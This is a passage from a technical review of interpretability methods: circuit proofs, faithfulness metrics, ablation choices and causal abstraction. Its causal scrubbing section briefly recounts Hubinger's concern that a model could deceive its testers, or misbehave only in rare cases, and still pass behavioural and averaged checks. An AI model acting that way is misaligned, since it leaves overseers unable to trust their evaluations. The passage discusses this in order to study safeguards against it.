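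Hadad and colleagues define two guarantees. A circuit is input-robust if its output stays within a tolerance δ of the full network's on every input within ε of a reference input, with the components outside the circuit fixed at a constant such as zero. It is patching-robust if its output on the reference inputs stays within δ of the full network's when the outside components are set to any values the network could produce on some input in a chosen region. To check either property, they combine the circuit and the full network into a single network and use a verifier to determine whether the two outputs can differ by more than δ.

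Researchers searched for circuits by removing components one at a time. One version tested each removal on three sample images of the same class, while the other required a proof of input-robustness around those images. They then checked how many circuits from the first version were input-robust.

| Task | Size when tested on samples | Share of these that were robust | Size when proved | Time per proved circuit |
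|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 12.6 neurons | 19.2% | 15.8 neurons | 10 minutes |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 of 72 filters | 46.5% | 19.2 of 72 filters | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 of 48 filters | 27.6% | 29.6 of 48 filters | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 5.8 of 8 filters | 9.5% | 6.8 of 8 filters | 3 minutes |

The proved circuits are all robust by construction, so the failure rate of ordinary circuits is more informative. A circuit that matches the network on three images may stop matching it after a change to those images too small for a person to notice. Ordinary circuits did somewhat better on patching-robustness, where between 33% and 63% passed.

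The networks were tiny by current standards. The digit classifier has layers of 13, 11 and 10 neurons and 10,479 parameters, and the others have between 8 and 72 convolutional filters. The neighbourhoods were small too. When Hadad and colleagues raised ε for the digits from 0.01 to 0.05, the average proved circuit grew to about 29 neurons, most of the network. In the classification tasks, the guarantee limits only the change in the correct class's score, so a proved circuit could still score another class higher and classify the image differently.

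"Minimal" has several meanings for circuits. A quasi-minimal circuit has at least one component whose removal breaks the guarantee, while in a locally minimal circuit, removing any single component breaks it. A toy network in the paper has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components. It outputs 1 when an odd number of the components equal 1. Component 1 computes x₂, components 2 and 3 both compute x₁, components 4 and 5 both output 1 when exactly one input is 1, and component 6 is always 0. The two matching pairs cancel, so the network outputs x₂.

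The full network is a quasi-minimal circuit for its own behaviour because removing component 1 changes the output, but it is not locally minimal because removing component 6 does not. Components 1, 2 and 3 form a locally minimal circuit, although removing 2 and 3 together leaves component 1, which produces the correct output alone. The number of checks needed to find a quasi-minimal circuit grows only logarithmically with the network's size, but for a locally minimal circuit it may grow quadratically.

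Adding a component to a correct circuit can make it incorrect, although a sufficient set of features stays sufficient when it grows. For example, component 1 is a correct circuit alone but not together with component 2. Hadad and colleagues prove that adding components cannot make a circuit incorrect if it must satisfy both guarantees and the components outside it may take any mixture of the allowed values. Under these conditions, removing components in a single pass finds a correct circuit that contains no smaller correct circuit.

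Methods that give up proof can handle much larger models. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (Tsui, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trains a program to propose many different minimal sets, using only a pass or fail for each proposal. The paper applies this method to circuits in Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with about 1.7 billion parameters, where a pass meant only that the circuit did well enough on sample prompts.

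### Whether knowing what suffices is enough

A common objection is that a guaranteed set identifies what was enough for the output but doesn't explain how the model used it. Ignatiev and colleagues encountered this problem with the digits. When they freed pixels starting from the top left corner, the remaining explanation was the bottom part of the image. They call it logically correct but admit that it may not give users "any reasonable hint on why" the network chose that digit. Freeing the pixels furthest from the centre first produced explanations that looked more sensible but had the same guarantee.

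The objection is hard to escape because the definition refers only to inputs and outputs, so models that always give the same outputs have the same sufficient sets. If the loan model consists of the two rules given earlier, adding a third that approves anyone with a good record and a guarantor would change no decisions, since the first two already approve those people. "Good record and guarantor" is a minimal set for both versions, but only the three-rule version has a rule that checks for that pair.

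For some purposes this doesn't matter. If an examiner has a sufficient set for a refusal and birthplace is not in it, changing the birthplace alone could not have reversed the refusal. No attribution in the previous section supports this conclusion. But the proof covers only one applicant, and the address or another feature in the set might still be a proxy for birthplace.

A developer repairing the model needs more than a guaranteed circuit, which identifies components but not what each one computes. There may also be several correct circuits. In the toy network, component 1 computes x₂ directly, while components 2 and 4 compute it by combining x₁ with a comparison of the two inputs. Both circuits match the network on every possible input, and removing any component from either would break the match. The developer therefore can't use a proof of sufficiency to decide which circuit better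 explains how the network gets its answer.

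## Circuits: faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Proofs like those of Hadad and colleagues cover only tiny networks, so researchers who study language models test circuits on sample prompts instead. They also require more than sufficiency, because a circuit that reproduces an output may leave out components the model relies on or include components that do nothing. A developer who edits the model based on such a circuit could miss the real cause of the output. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) proposed tests for faithfulness (whether the circuit reproduces the model's output), completeness (whether it includes every component the model relies on) and minimality (whether it includes only those components). They applied the tests to their circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Later researchers have used this circuit more than any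 other to check their own methods.

### The indirect object task

A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues generated prompts by filling 15 templates with random names, places and items. They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the correct name minus its raw score for the other name. Across 100,000 prompts, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model scored the correct name higher 99.3% of the time.

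A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that appear twice and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argue that GPT-2 small does roughly this with 26 of its 144 attention heads. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Two induction heads produce the same signal by another route, using heads that copy information from the previous token. S-inhibition heads carry the signal to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name-mover heads attend to Mary instead of John and copy her name to the output. A few negative name movers lower Mary's score, perhaps to keep the model from giving too much probability to wrong answers. Back-up name movers copy the name when the ordinary name movers are disabled.

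Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output. They replaced one head's signal with the signal it sends on a prompt with different names, and looked for the heads where this lowered the logit difference most. They then used the same method to find the heads that feed into those.

### Three tests

To run a circuit alone, a researcher has to replace the outputs of the heads outside it. Setting them to zero can disrupt later layers that rely on their usual values. Wang and colleagues instead used mean ablation, which replaces each output with its average over a set of reference prompts. These prompts followed the same templates but contained three unrelated names, so the averages preserve the information that a name should come next, but not which name.

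Let F(C) be the average logit difference when everything outside the circuit C is ablated, and F(M) the figure for the whole model. C∖K is the circuit with the set of heads K ablated as well. The three requirements are:

Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.

Completeness: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every set K of heads in C.

A circuit C is minimal if, for every head v in C, there is a set K of other heads in C for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

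Faithfulness has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere, since it only compares the circuit's outputs with the model's. Completeness requires the circuit and the model to keep behaving alike when the same parts are removed from both. Minimality requires each head in the circuit to affect its performance, at least when some of the other heads have been removed.

The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the model's, so it achieved 87% of the model's performance. Every head passed the minimality test, but the threshold was low, and some heads changed the result by only about 1% of the original logit difference. The completeness results were mixed. The circuit and the model stayed close when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or a whole class of heads. But when they searched for sets that would widen the gap between the two, they found one that produced a gap of 3.09, nearly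 as large as the model's full logit difference. The sets found this way mixed heads from several classes, and they could not say what the sets had in common.

### Why back-up heads make completeness the hard test

Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, and gives the right answer if either works. C₁ alone is perfectly faithful but incomplete, because it leaves out C₂. Ablating C₁ from both the proposed circuit and the full model exposes the omission, since nothing is left of the circuit while the model still answers correctly using C₂. The example also shows why the minimality test removes other heads first, because either circuit looks unnecessary while the other is intact.

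When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name mover heads in GPT-2 small at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. They identified eight of these as backups. They suspect that the redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network.

A circuit can leave out back-up heads and still be faithful. Wang and colleagues built a simpler circuit without back-ups or negative name movers, and its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, closer than that of the full circuit. But when they removed random sets of heads from both the simpler circuit and the model, the circuit's behavior no longer matched the model's. Anyone choosing between the two circuits on faithfulness alone would therefore pick the simpler one, even though it leaves out more of the model.

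In practice, researchers also can't confirm completeness by testing every subset, since 26 heads have about 67 million of them. They can search for a subset on which the circuit fails, but if they don't find one, it may still exist.

Back-ups also distort the scores of individual heads, because they can compensate when another head is removed. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) scored the name movers in GPT-2 small by the effect of removing them. The back-ups scored 0.74 and the primary ones only 0.14. When they held later components at their original values to prevent compensation, the primaries scored 1.16 and the back-ups 0.60. But building this correction into a method for finding circuits lowered the quality of the circuits in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B.

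### How the score depends on the ablation

The 87% figure comes from one way of running the test. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. It then varied the method one choice at a time for the indirect object circuit.

One choice is whether to ablate nodes or edges. A node is a component, such as an attention head, and an edge is the connection through which one component's output reaches another. Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what only one of them receives. Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges but tested it by ablating nodes. Miller and colleagues ablated edges at the token positions the circuit specifies, which is the closest match to the original hypothesis,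 and found a median score well over 100%. A score above 100% means that the circuit favours the correct name more strongly than the whole model does.

Ablating every token position instead of only those outside the circuit lowered the score. So did resample ablation, which uses the activation from a single other prompt instead of an average. Averaging over more reference prompts raised the score.

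The faithfulness score also depended on whether researchers averaged over prompts before or after computing percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Averaging first gives 2 out of 2.5, or 80%. Computing a percentage for each prompt gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they computed the percentages first.

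Either average hides large differences between prompts. Some individual scores reached tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the model's own logit difference was close to zero, and the middle half of the scores could span as much as 50 percentage points. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many of the prompts. Such a circuit would be a poor guide for an applicant who wants to know about one refusal.

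Some of these disagreements have a right answer. For example, a circuit defined by edges should be tested on edges. But Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. They show this with a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known because a compiler wrote its weights. The model computes the proportion of characters so far that are x's. One of its edges carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the edge belongs in the circuit. Resample ablation replaces it with an identical copy, so the edge can be left out. Each circuit is a correct answer to a different question. Similarly, zero ablation suits a researcher who wants to include whatever makes GPT-2 small produce a name at all, while mean ablation suits one who takes that for granted.

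A more recent case shows how much the reference value can affect the result. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied how models of three to four billion parameters learn arbitrary labels from a prompt. The prompt might label pleasant sentences "foo" and complaints "bar", then end with a sentence for the model to label. They measured the margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. In Qwen3-4B, they kept 67 named heads and replaced the output of every other head at the final position with a reference value.

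The circuit kept none of the margin when the reference values were averages over ordinary text. With rare words as labels, the margin fell from 1.13 to −0.79, about the same as when keeping 67 random heads (−0.83) or no heads (−0.82). Gao and Gao then took the reference values from matched prompts with the same pair of labels. The circuit, by then enlarged to 79 heads, kept a margin of about 0.67 out of 1.14, or roughly 60%, while a random set kept 0.16. The twelve extra heads cannot account for most of this change, because the random set's margin also rose by about one unit. The matching had to be strict, because mixing prompts with different label pairs in an early version shifted some results by almost as much as the whole margin.

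They later added 110 heads that matter when the labels are meaningful words. The resulting circuit of 189 heads outperformed the intact model, partly because it omits many late heads that suppress the answer. Because the circuit lacks this suppression, its high score doesn't show that it accurately describes the model.

Their circuit also fits minimality poorly. Removing any single head lowered the margin by at most 0.14, but removing twenty of the heads that read the labels lowered it by 0.74. No head writes more than 0.2 of the answer directly, so several have to act together to produce it. Gao and Gao did not run Wang and colleagues' version of the minimality test, in which a head may count as necessary once others are removed. They describe groups of heads by what each group reads and writes, and do not claim that every member is needed.

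### Comparing circuits with chance

If scores depend this much on the method, a score of 87% means little without something to compare it with. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned the requirements into statistical tests and applied three strict ones to six published circuits.

- In the equivalence test, the circuit and the model should be about equally likely to do better than each other on a random prompt.
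- In the independence test, the model without the circuit should have scores that are statistically unrelated to those of the intact model.
- In the minimality test, removing an edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge that the researchers added at random.

Two of the circuits came from compiled transformers with known algorithms, and both passed all three tests. Researchers had found the other four in trained models. Of these, a circuit for completing repeated sequences passed the independence and minimality tests, and one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The indirect object circuit failed all three tests, as did another circuit in GPT-2 small, which completes phrases like "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

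Failing the equivalence test is a mild criticism, because a circuit that did slightly worse than the model on every prompt would fail it. Failing the minimality test is more serious. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the indirect object circuit's edges, and about half of the year circuit's, with little effect on how well the circuits matched the model. This doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues, who tested heads instead of edges and removed other heads first. A back-up head's edges may well look useless while the primary heads are working.

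Shi and colleagues also compared the circuits with random ones. The indirect object circuit matched the model better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. This suggests that its heads, which were chosen by careful experiment, are clearly not arbitrary, even if they don't meet the ideal.

With resample ablation, removing the indirect object circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This anomaly disappeared with zero ablation, and Shi and colleagues conclude that measuring the effect of removing a circuit is not enough to evaluate it.

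### What else a removal destroys

Removing a circuit may also stop a behaviour because it breaks something the model needs for everything. Cutting the power to a building stops the lift, but the power supply does not explain how the lift works. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore measure the damage to other tasks. Let Y be the model's logit difference on a task. Their measure of necessity, called kill, is

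Kill(C) = (Y intact − Y with C replaced) / (Y intact − Y with all candidate heads replaced)

where each replaced head takes its value from a prompt with a different answer. The measure of specificity, called net, subtracts the average damage to the other tasks:

Net(C) = min(1, Kill(C)) − average over other tasks j of max(0, Killⱼ(C))

A circuit with a kill score of 0.9 on its own task and an average of 0.4 on the others has a net score of 0.5.

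The two measures can disagree sharply. EAP-IG, a popular method, uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing each component, much as integrated gradients scores input features. On Qwen3-1.7B, one version of it matched the strongest methods on kill for four of five tasks, but its net score was negative on three. It often ranked the same heads highest on different tasks. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' method scores heads in sets instead of one at a time. With one setting per model, it averaged 0.48 on net over fifteen combinations of model and task, compared with 0.47 for replacing each head in turn and measuring the effect. Their method scores much better than EAP-IG but negligibly better than measuring each head's effect directly, though on the largest model it is several times faster than direct measurement.

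The method used to combine faithfulness scores across circuit sizes can change which circuits score higher. One comparison tested two rankings of components. The first recovered the behaviour with very small circuits, while the second recovered nothing until the circuit included about 1% of the components, and then scored above the full model. The usual summary, the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, gave the second ranking the higher score, 1.01 to 0.94. A summary that gives more weight to small circuits put the first ahead, 0.76 to 0.59.

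### Circuits that look the same for every task

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) made the broadest check of whether a circuit belongs to its task. They propose that a circuit must be consistent, meaning that mostly the same parts appear on every example of the task, and specific, meaning that it differs from the circuits for other tasks.

They used six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects, multiple-choice questions about colours mentioned in the prompt, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. The five models had between two and four billion parameters and came from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every part of the model and took the top 10% as that example's circuit. The task's circuit was made up of the parts that appeared in at least half of the example circuits. They did this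 once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the parts, and once with individual neurons inside the MLP blocks. They used two scoring methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP). RelP replaces the gradient with a different backward signal.

Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. The specificity gap is the loss of accuracy on a task from removing its own circuit, minus the average loss from removing another task's circuit. Li and Subramani removed circuits by zero ablation, and their conclusions held with mean ablation.

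| Measure | Scoring method | Heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse across examples (median) | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Reuse across examples (median) | RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap | EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap | RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of heads and blocks are thus consistent but barely specific. Removing the circuit for science questions, for example, hurts a model's addition about as much as removing the circuit for addition does. The circuits still matter, since removing them did more harm than removing a random set of components of the same size and type for most tasks, though not for Boolean logic.

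Neurons gave the opposite result. Their circuits were specific, but the circuit for any one example shared very little with those for other examples of the same task. The indirect object task was an exception, because removing its neuron circuit left accuracy on the task unchanged. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits over learned features behaved much like those over neurons.

The overlap between circuits explains most of this. Overlap is the size of two sets' intersection divided by the size of their union, so it is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets that share nothing. With EAP-IG, the circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. One of the other three was a head that mostly attends to the first token, whatever the prompt. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving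 the MLP blocks out of their search, so their circuit explains little about what those blocks do. GPT-2 small could not perform the task when they removed every MLP block after the first layer.

Li and Subramani also removed only the components that belonged to one task's circuit and not to another's. For most tasks, this damaged other tasks about as much as the target task, or more. But removing the components exclusive to addition eliminated 95% of accuracy on addition and an average of 25% on the other tasks. Task-specific components can therefore exist, but a standard circuit does not distinguish them from shared ones.

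The circuits depended more on the scoring method than on the task. EAP-IG's and RelP's circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, less than half the overlap between EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks.

Li and Subramani consider a more favourable reading, in which models reuse general-purpose machinery because doing so helps them generalise. If so, the shared parts may be worth studying in their own right, but a developer who wants to remove a loan model's reliance on birthplace without damaging its other judgements still needs a circuit specific to that reliance.

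### The same task in different words

Researchers usually find a circuit by averaging over many prompts, which assumes that the model handles all of them in the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this assumption by mixing prompts from two unrelated tasks, addition and remembering which object is in which box, and looking for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They scored the circuit on a scale where 0 means no better than ablating everything and 1 means as good as the full model.

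The circuit for addition scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on boxes. The circuit for boxes scored 0.60 on boxes and 0.12 on addition. The circuit from the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, and all but 2% of its edges came from one or both of the separate circuits. A high faithfulness score therefore can't show that a circuit carries out a single mechanism, because a circuit that combines two mechanisms can score just as high.

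Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote variants that changed the sentence structure, difficulty or subject matter while keeping the task the same, such as indirect object sentences with three people instead of two. For each pair of variants, they checked whether each variant's circuit worked about as well on the other variant as the other's own circuit did. Across three models, both circuits transferred in 43 of 136 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. For indirect objects, the counts were 3, 14 and 4. The losses could be large. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit found using prompts about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on those prompts and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth.

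The seven cases where transfer failed in both directions are the best evidence that a model uses different mechanisms for one task. Transfer in only one direction is harder to interpret, because one variant's mechanism might contain the other's. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by which edges matter for them before looking for circuits, and they treat the groups as hypotheses to test.

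### Whether different circuits carry out one mechanism

A defender of circuits can reply that two different lists of components may describe the same computation. The best evidence for this comes from *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026). They used a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated tokens, then A B C, and must produce D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They ran three searches per condition in each of five Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and found 75 circuits in total.

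The search method apparently chose among edges that would work equally well, and small differences in the prompts decided which ones it picked. When Bayat Makou and colleagues added the edges found only in one band to the edges common to all conditions, the performance gain on the other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on that band. Only 1% to 2% of these band-specific edges appeared in every repeat search on the same band. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The circuits had looked specialised because those from the same band overlapped slightly more than those from different bands, and because the circuits for rare tokens were bigger in the four larger models.

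Bayat Makou and colleagues could see this only by testing exact edges. Many studies instead keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit. Doing so raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the differences. They also checked that their tests could detect real specialisation by training small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. In six of these models, copying and recall relied on different components, and the tests detected this.

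The reply is convincing for copying, and Rai and colleagues' results agree with it there, since their sequence-completion task is also a form of copying and all nine of its pairs transferred in both directions. The evidence doesn't extend to their other tasks. Adding a third person or asking about the eighth object may require a different method, whereas changing how common the tokens are leaves the structure of the problem alone. Bayat Makou and colleagues also found some one-way transfer, which they attribute to the larger circuits containing most of the smaller ones. This can't explain Rai and colleagues' results, because they compared circuits of equal size. However, Rai and colleagues judged transfer against the variation expected from resampling the test prompts, which doesn't account for the variation between repeated searches that Bayat Makou and colleagues observed. Some of the failures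 to transfer that Rai and colleagues report may therefore come from the search rather than the model.

If the reply is right, it also means that a circuit found by one search is only one of many possible descriptions. Bayat Makou and colleagues point to work by Méloux and colleagues in which several different circuits in toy networks each passed every test. The edges that recur across repeated searches are then a safer basis for an edit or an explanation than any single circuit.

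Matching lists of components don't prove that two prompts share a mechanism either. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a study of the indirect object task by Franco and colleagues, in which the same name-mover head kept its role across sentence templates but carried entirely different internal signals. Researchers therefore have to compare the signals as well as the components. Bayat Makou and colleagues did this for copying by swapping internal activations between frequency bands, and found the activations interchangeable.

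## Matching a network to an algorithm

Even a correct list of components leaves out what they compute. A loan model might divide an applicant's debt by their income and compare the ratio with a limit, or it might add separate penalties for high debt and low income, and the same neurons could carry out either method. A developer who wants to change how the model treats debt has to know which method it uses. Some researchers therefore expect an explanation to name the network's algorithm, meaning the intermediate quantities it computes and how each one affects the next.

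A named algorithm can be tested in a way that a list of components can't. If the network computes a ratio, changing only that ratio inside the network should change the decision the same way it would in the algorithm. The theory of causal abstraction makes this idea precise. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses the theory as a common language for many of the field's methods, including circuit analysis.

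### One swap, worked through

Psychologists test infants and animals by showing them two pairs of objects and asking whether the pairs are alike. The pairs count as alike if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. An obvious algorithm for this task has two intermediate variables. B₁ is 1 if the objects in the first pair match and 0 if they don't, and B₂ is defined the same way for the second pair. The answer is "yes" if B₁ = B₂.

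Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a hand-built network for the task. Its inputs x₁ to x₄ are each 0 or 1, and its first layer has four neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

The remaining layers compute y = max(0, |a − b| − 0.99(a + b)), where a = h₁ + h₂ and b = h₃ + h₄, and the network's answer is "yes" when y is 0. In the proposed match, neurons 1 and 2 together represent B₁, which is 1 when their activations are equal, and neurons 3 and 4 represent B₂ in the same way.

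An interchange intervention tests this match. The researcher runs the network on one input, called the base, but sets neurons 1 and 2 to the activations they have on another input, called the source. The researcher then makes the same swap in the algorithm, replacing B₁ with its value on the source, and compares the algorithm's answer with the network's.

| | Base | Source | Base with B₁ from the source |
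|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs x₁ to x₄ | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Algorithm's B₁ and B₂ | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Algorithm's answer | yes | yes | no |
| Network's h₁ to h₄ | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Network's y | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Network's answer | yes | yes | no |

The network outputs "yes" for both inputs, but the swap produces a "no", as the algorithm predicts. There would be no reason to expect this result from a network that computed its answers differently.

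The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if each variable has its own separate set of neurons and every intervention on those sets has the effect that the algorithm predicts. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not by itself establish where in the network each variable is, so the separate sets are an extra requirement. Most real matches are imperfect, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of activation swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

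### Alignment maps

Trained networks tend to spread each variable over many neurons that also carry other variables. When researchers trained a network on the pairs task, they could not match the algorithm to separate sets of neurons, but they found a match after rotating the space of activations.

The rotation is an example of an alignment map, a reversible function φ that re-expresses a layer's activations h in new coordinates. The researcher makes the swap in those coordinates and then converts back:

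h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h_base), with the chosen coordinates taken from φ(h_source))

Distributed alignment search finds φ by gradient descent. It keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts φ until the swaps produce the answers that the algorithm predicts. The researcher then measures accuracy on new pairs of inputs. The usual version allows only rotations. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses the method to study a Llama model and concludes that the model does base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts.

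The search selects a map because the swaps work under it, so high accuracy may come from the network, the map or both.

### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing tests a proposed algorithm with swaps that should change nothing. Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced it in 2022. It has four steps:

1. Write the algorithm as a graph and match each of its steps to a part of the network. Any part without a match counts as irrelevant.
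2. Take an input and work backwards from the output. For each part that feeds the output, pick another input on which the matching step of the algorithm has the same value.
3. Do the same for the parts that feed those parts, picking new inputs each time. Give the irrelevant parts their activations from random inputs.
4. Run the network on this patchwork of activations, repeat for many inputs, and compare the average loss with the loss of the untouched network.

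In the pairs network, suppose the hypothesis is that neurons 1 and 2 carry only whether the first pair matches. Then on the input 1, 1, 0, 0, we can replace their activations with those from any input whose first pair matches, such as 0, 0, 1, 0, and the answer stays "yes". A false hypothesis might be that they carry the value of x₁. This allows us to use activations from 1, 0, 1, 0, where x₁ is also 1, but doing so changes the answer to "no". Such errors raise the loss and count against the hypothesis.

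Researchers usually report the share of the loss that a hypothesis recovers. If the loss is normally 1.0, rises to 3.0 when the correct answers are shuffled among the inputs, and is 1.4 after scrubbing, the hypothesis recovers 80%.

*Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (Hubinger, 2023) considers using causal scrubbing to check whether developers understand their models. Hubinger wanted this check because a model that deceives its testers could pass tests of its behaviour. His main objection was that scrubbing establishes only that an explanation is sufficient, so it would accept the hypothesis that the whole model is relevant to every behaviour. Under that hypothesis no two inputs count as equivalent, so scrubbing changes no activations and the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss without explaining anything.

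A reply in the comments described two remedies from Redwood's experiments, which used gradient descent to learn explanations. One was to penalise larger explanations, with size measured by how many dimensions of the residual stream the model uses under the explanation. The other was to let an adversary add back parts that the explanation left out as unimportant, and to reject the explanation if this had a sizable effect. The adversary is useful because omissions can cancel out. If one omitted part raises the right answer's score by 2 and another lowers it by 2, leaving out both looks harmless, but adding one back shifts the score by 2. GPT-2 small has heads with opposing effects like these on the indirect object task.

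The size penalty rules out the empty explanation, but someone still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a smaller explanation. An explanation that only lists dimensions also does not specify an algorithm. The commenter acknowledged that the remedies did not meet every concern. Hubinger also objected that scrubbing averages over a chosen set of inputs, so a model that misbehaves only in rare circumstances could pass. He wanted a guarantee for the worst case. The same criticism applies to interchange intervention accuracy.

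### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a more damaging result. If the alignment map can be any reversible function, then any algorithm that solves a task matches any network that solves it, and interchange interventions will never reveal a mismatch. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
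- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activations that would produce it.
- The network has a neuron for each variable in the algorithm, in a suitable order, and at least one spare neuron in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer to every input.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for large networks. They prove that the second almost surely holds for transformers with random weights, if rounding is ignored, but concede that the third can fail in theory.

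The proof works because each input produces distinct activations. A complicated enough map can therefore identify the input, compute the values of the algorithm's variables and store them in separate coordinates. After a swap, the reverse map can compute the algorithm's new answer and output activations that make the network produce it. The network doesn't have to implement the algorithm, because the map can compute all of it.

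A small circuit from Geiger and colleagues illustrates the trick. It solves the pairs task with two internal variables. D₁ records whether the first pair matches, D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D₂. Nothing else in the circuit uses D₁, so changing it does not affect the output. We can define new coordinates B₁ and B₂, where B₁ = D₁ and B₂ is 1 if D₁ = D₂ and 0 otherwise. This map is reversible, and on ordinary inputs B₁ and B₂ have the same values as in the two-step algorithm.

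On the base input from the table, all four variables equal 1. Swapping in B₁ = 0 from the source while keeping B₂ = 1 sets D₁ to 0, and D₂ must equal D₁. The circuit then outputs "no", as the algorithm predicts. It passes the test even though it never compares B₁ with B₂, because the comparison happens in the map.

Sutter and colleagues then checked whether gradient descent could find such maps, using reversible neural networks as φ. They began with a three-layer network trained on the pairs task. With rotations, accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, which would suggest that the two variables are no longer easily accessible there. With the flexible maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, and it exceeded 80% even on networks with random weights. None of the maps could match an algorithm whose only intermediate variable was a copy of the first input, and accuracy stayed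 near 50%. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps, so the theorem's perfect map may exist but not be easy to find.

They also tested Pythia models on the indirect object task. The proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the two names appeared in the order ABAB or ABBA. In models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, the flexible maps reached 100% accuracy when the weights were random. Untrained models cannot do the task, so the algorithm must have come from the maps. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network gives the right answers.

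The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. The most complex map was nearly perfect at every checkpoint, including the ones before that step. Rotations approached perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model and roughly followed the model's own performance. But when Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, accuracy was low.

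### Two pathways to one output

Several explanations can fit the same network even without an elaborate map between the network and the algorithm. Méloux and colleagues (2025) searched toy networks exhaustively, both by finding circuits and then interpreting them and by starting from candidate algorithms and looking for matching parts of the network. They found many incompatible explanations with each method, even in random networks, and many remained after they required circuits to be faithful and minimal.

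*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reduces the problem to a network with two internal nodes. Its title refers to a study in which a standard analysis of a dead salmon's brain scan found activity that seemed to predict emotions. The network's input X is 0 or 1. Nodes A and B both copy X, and the output is Y = A OR B, which equals X. A circuit keeps some of the nodes and sets the others to 0. The table compares each circuit's predictions with the network's output, first on ordinary inputs and then with one node forced to 1.

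| Circuit | Ordinary inputs | A forced to 1 | B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither node | Wrong when X = 1 | Always wrong | Always wrong |
| A only | Right | Right | Wrong when X = 0 |
| B only | Right | Wrong when X = 0 | Right |
| A and B | Right | Right | Right |

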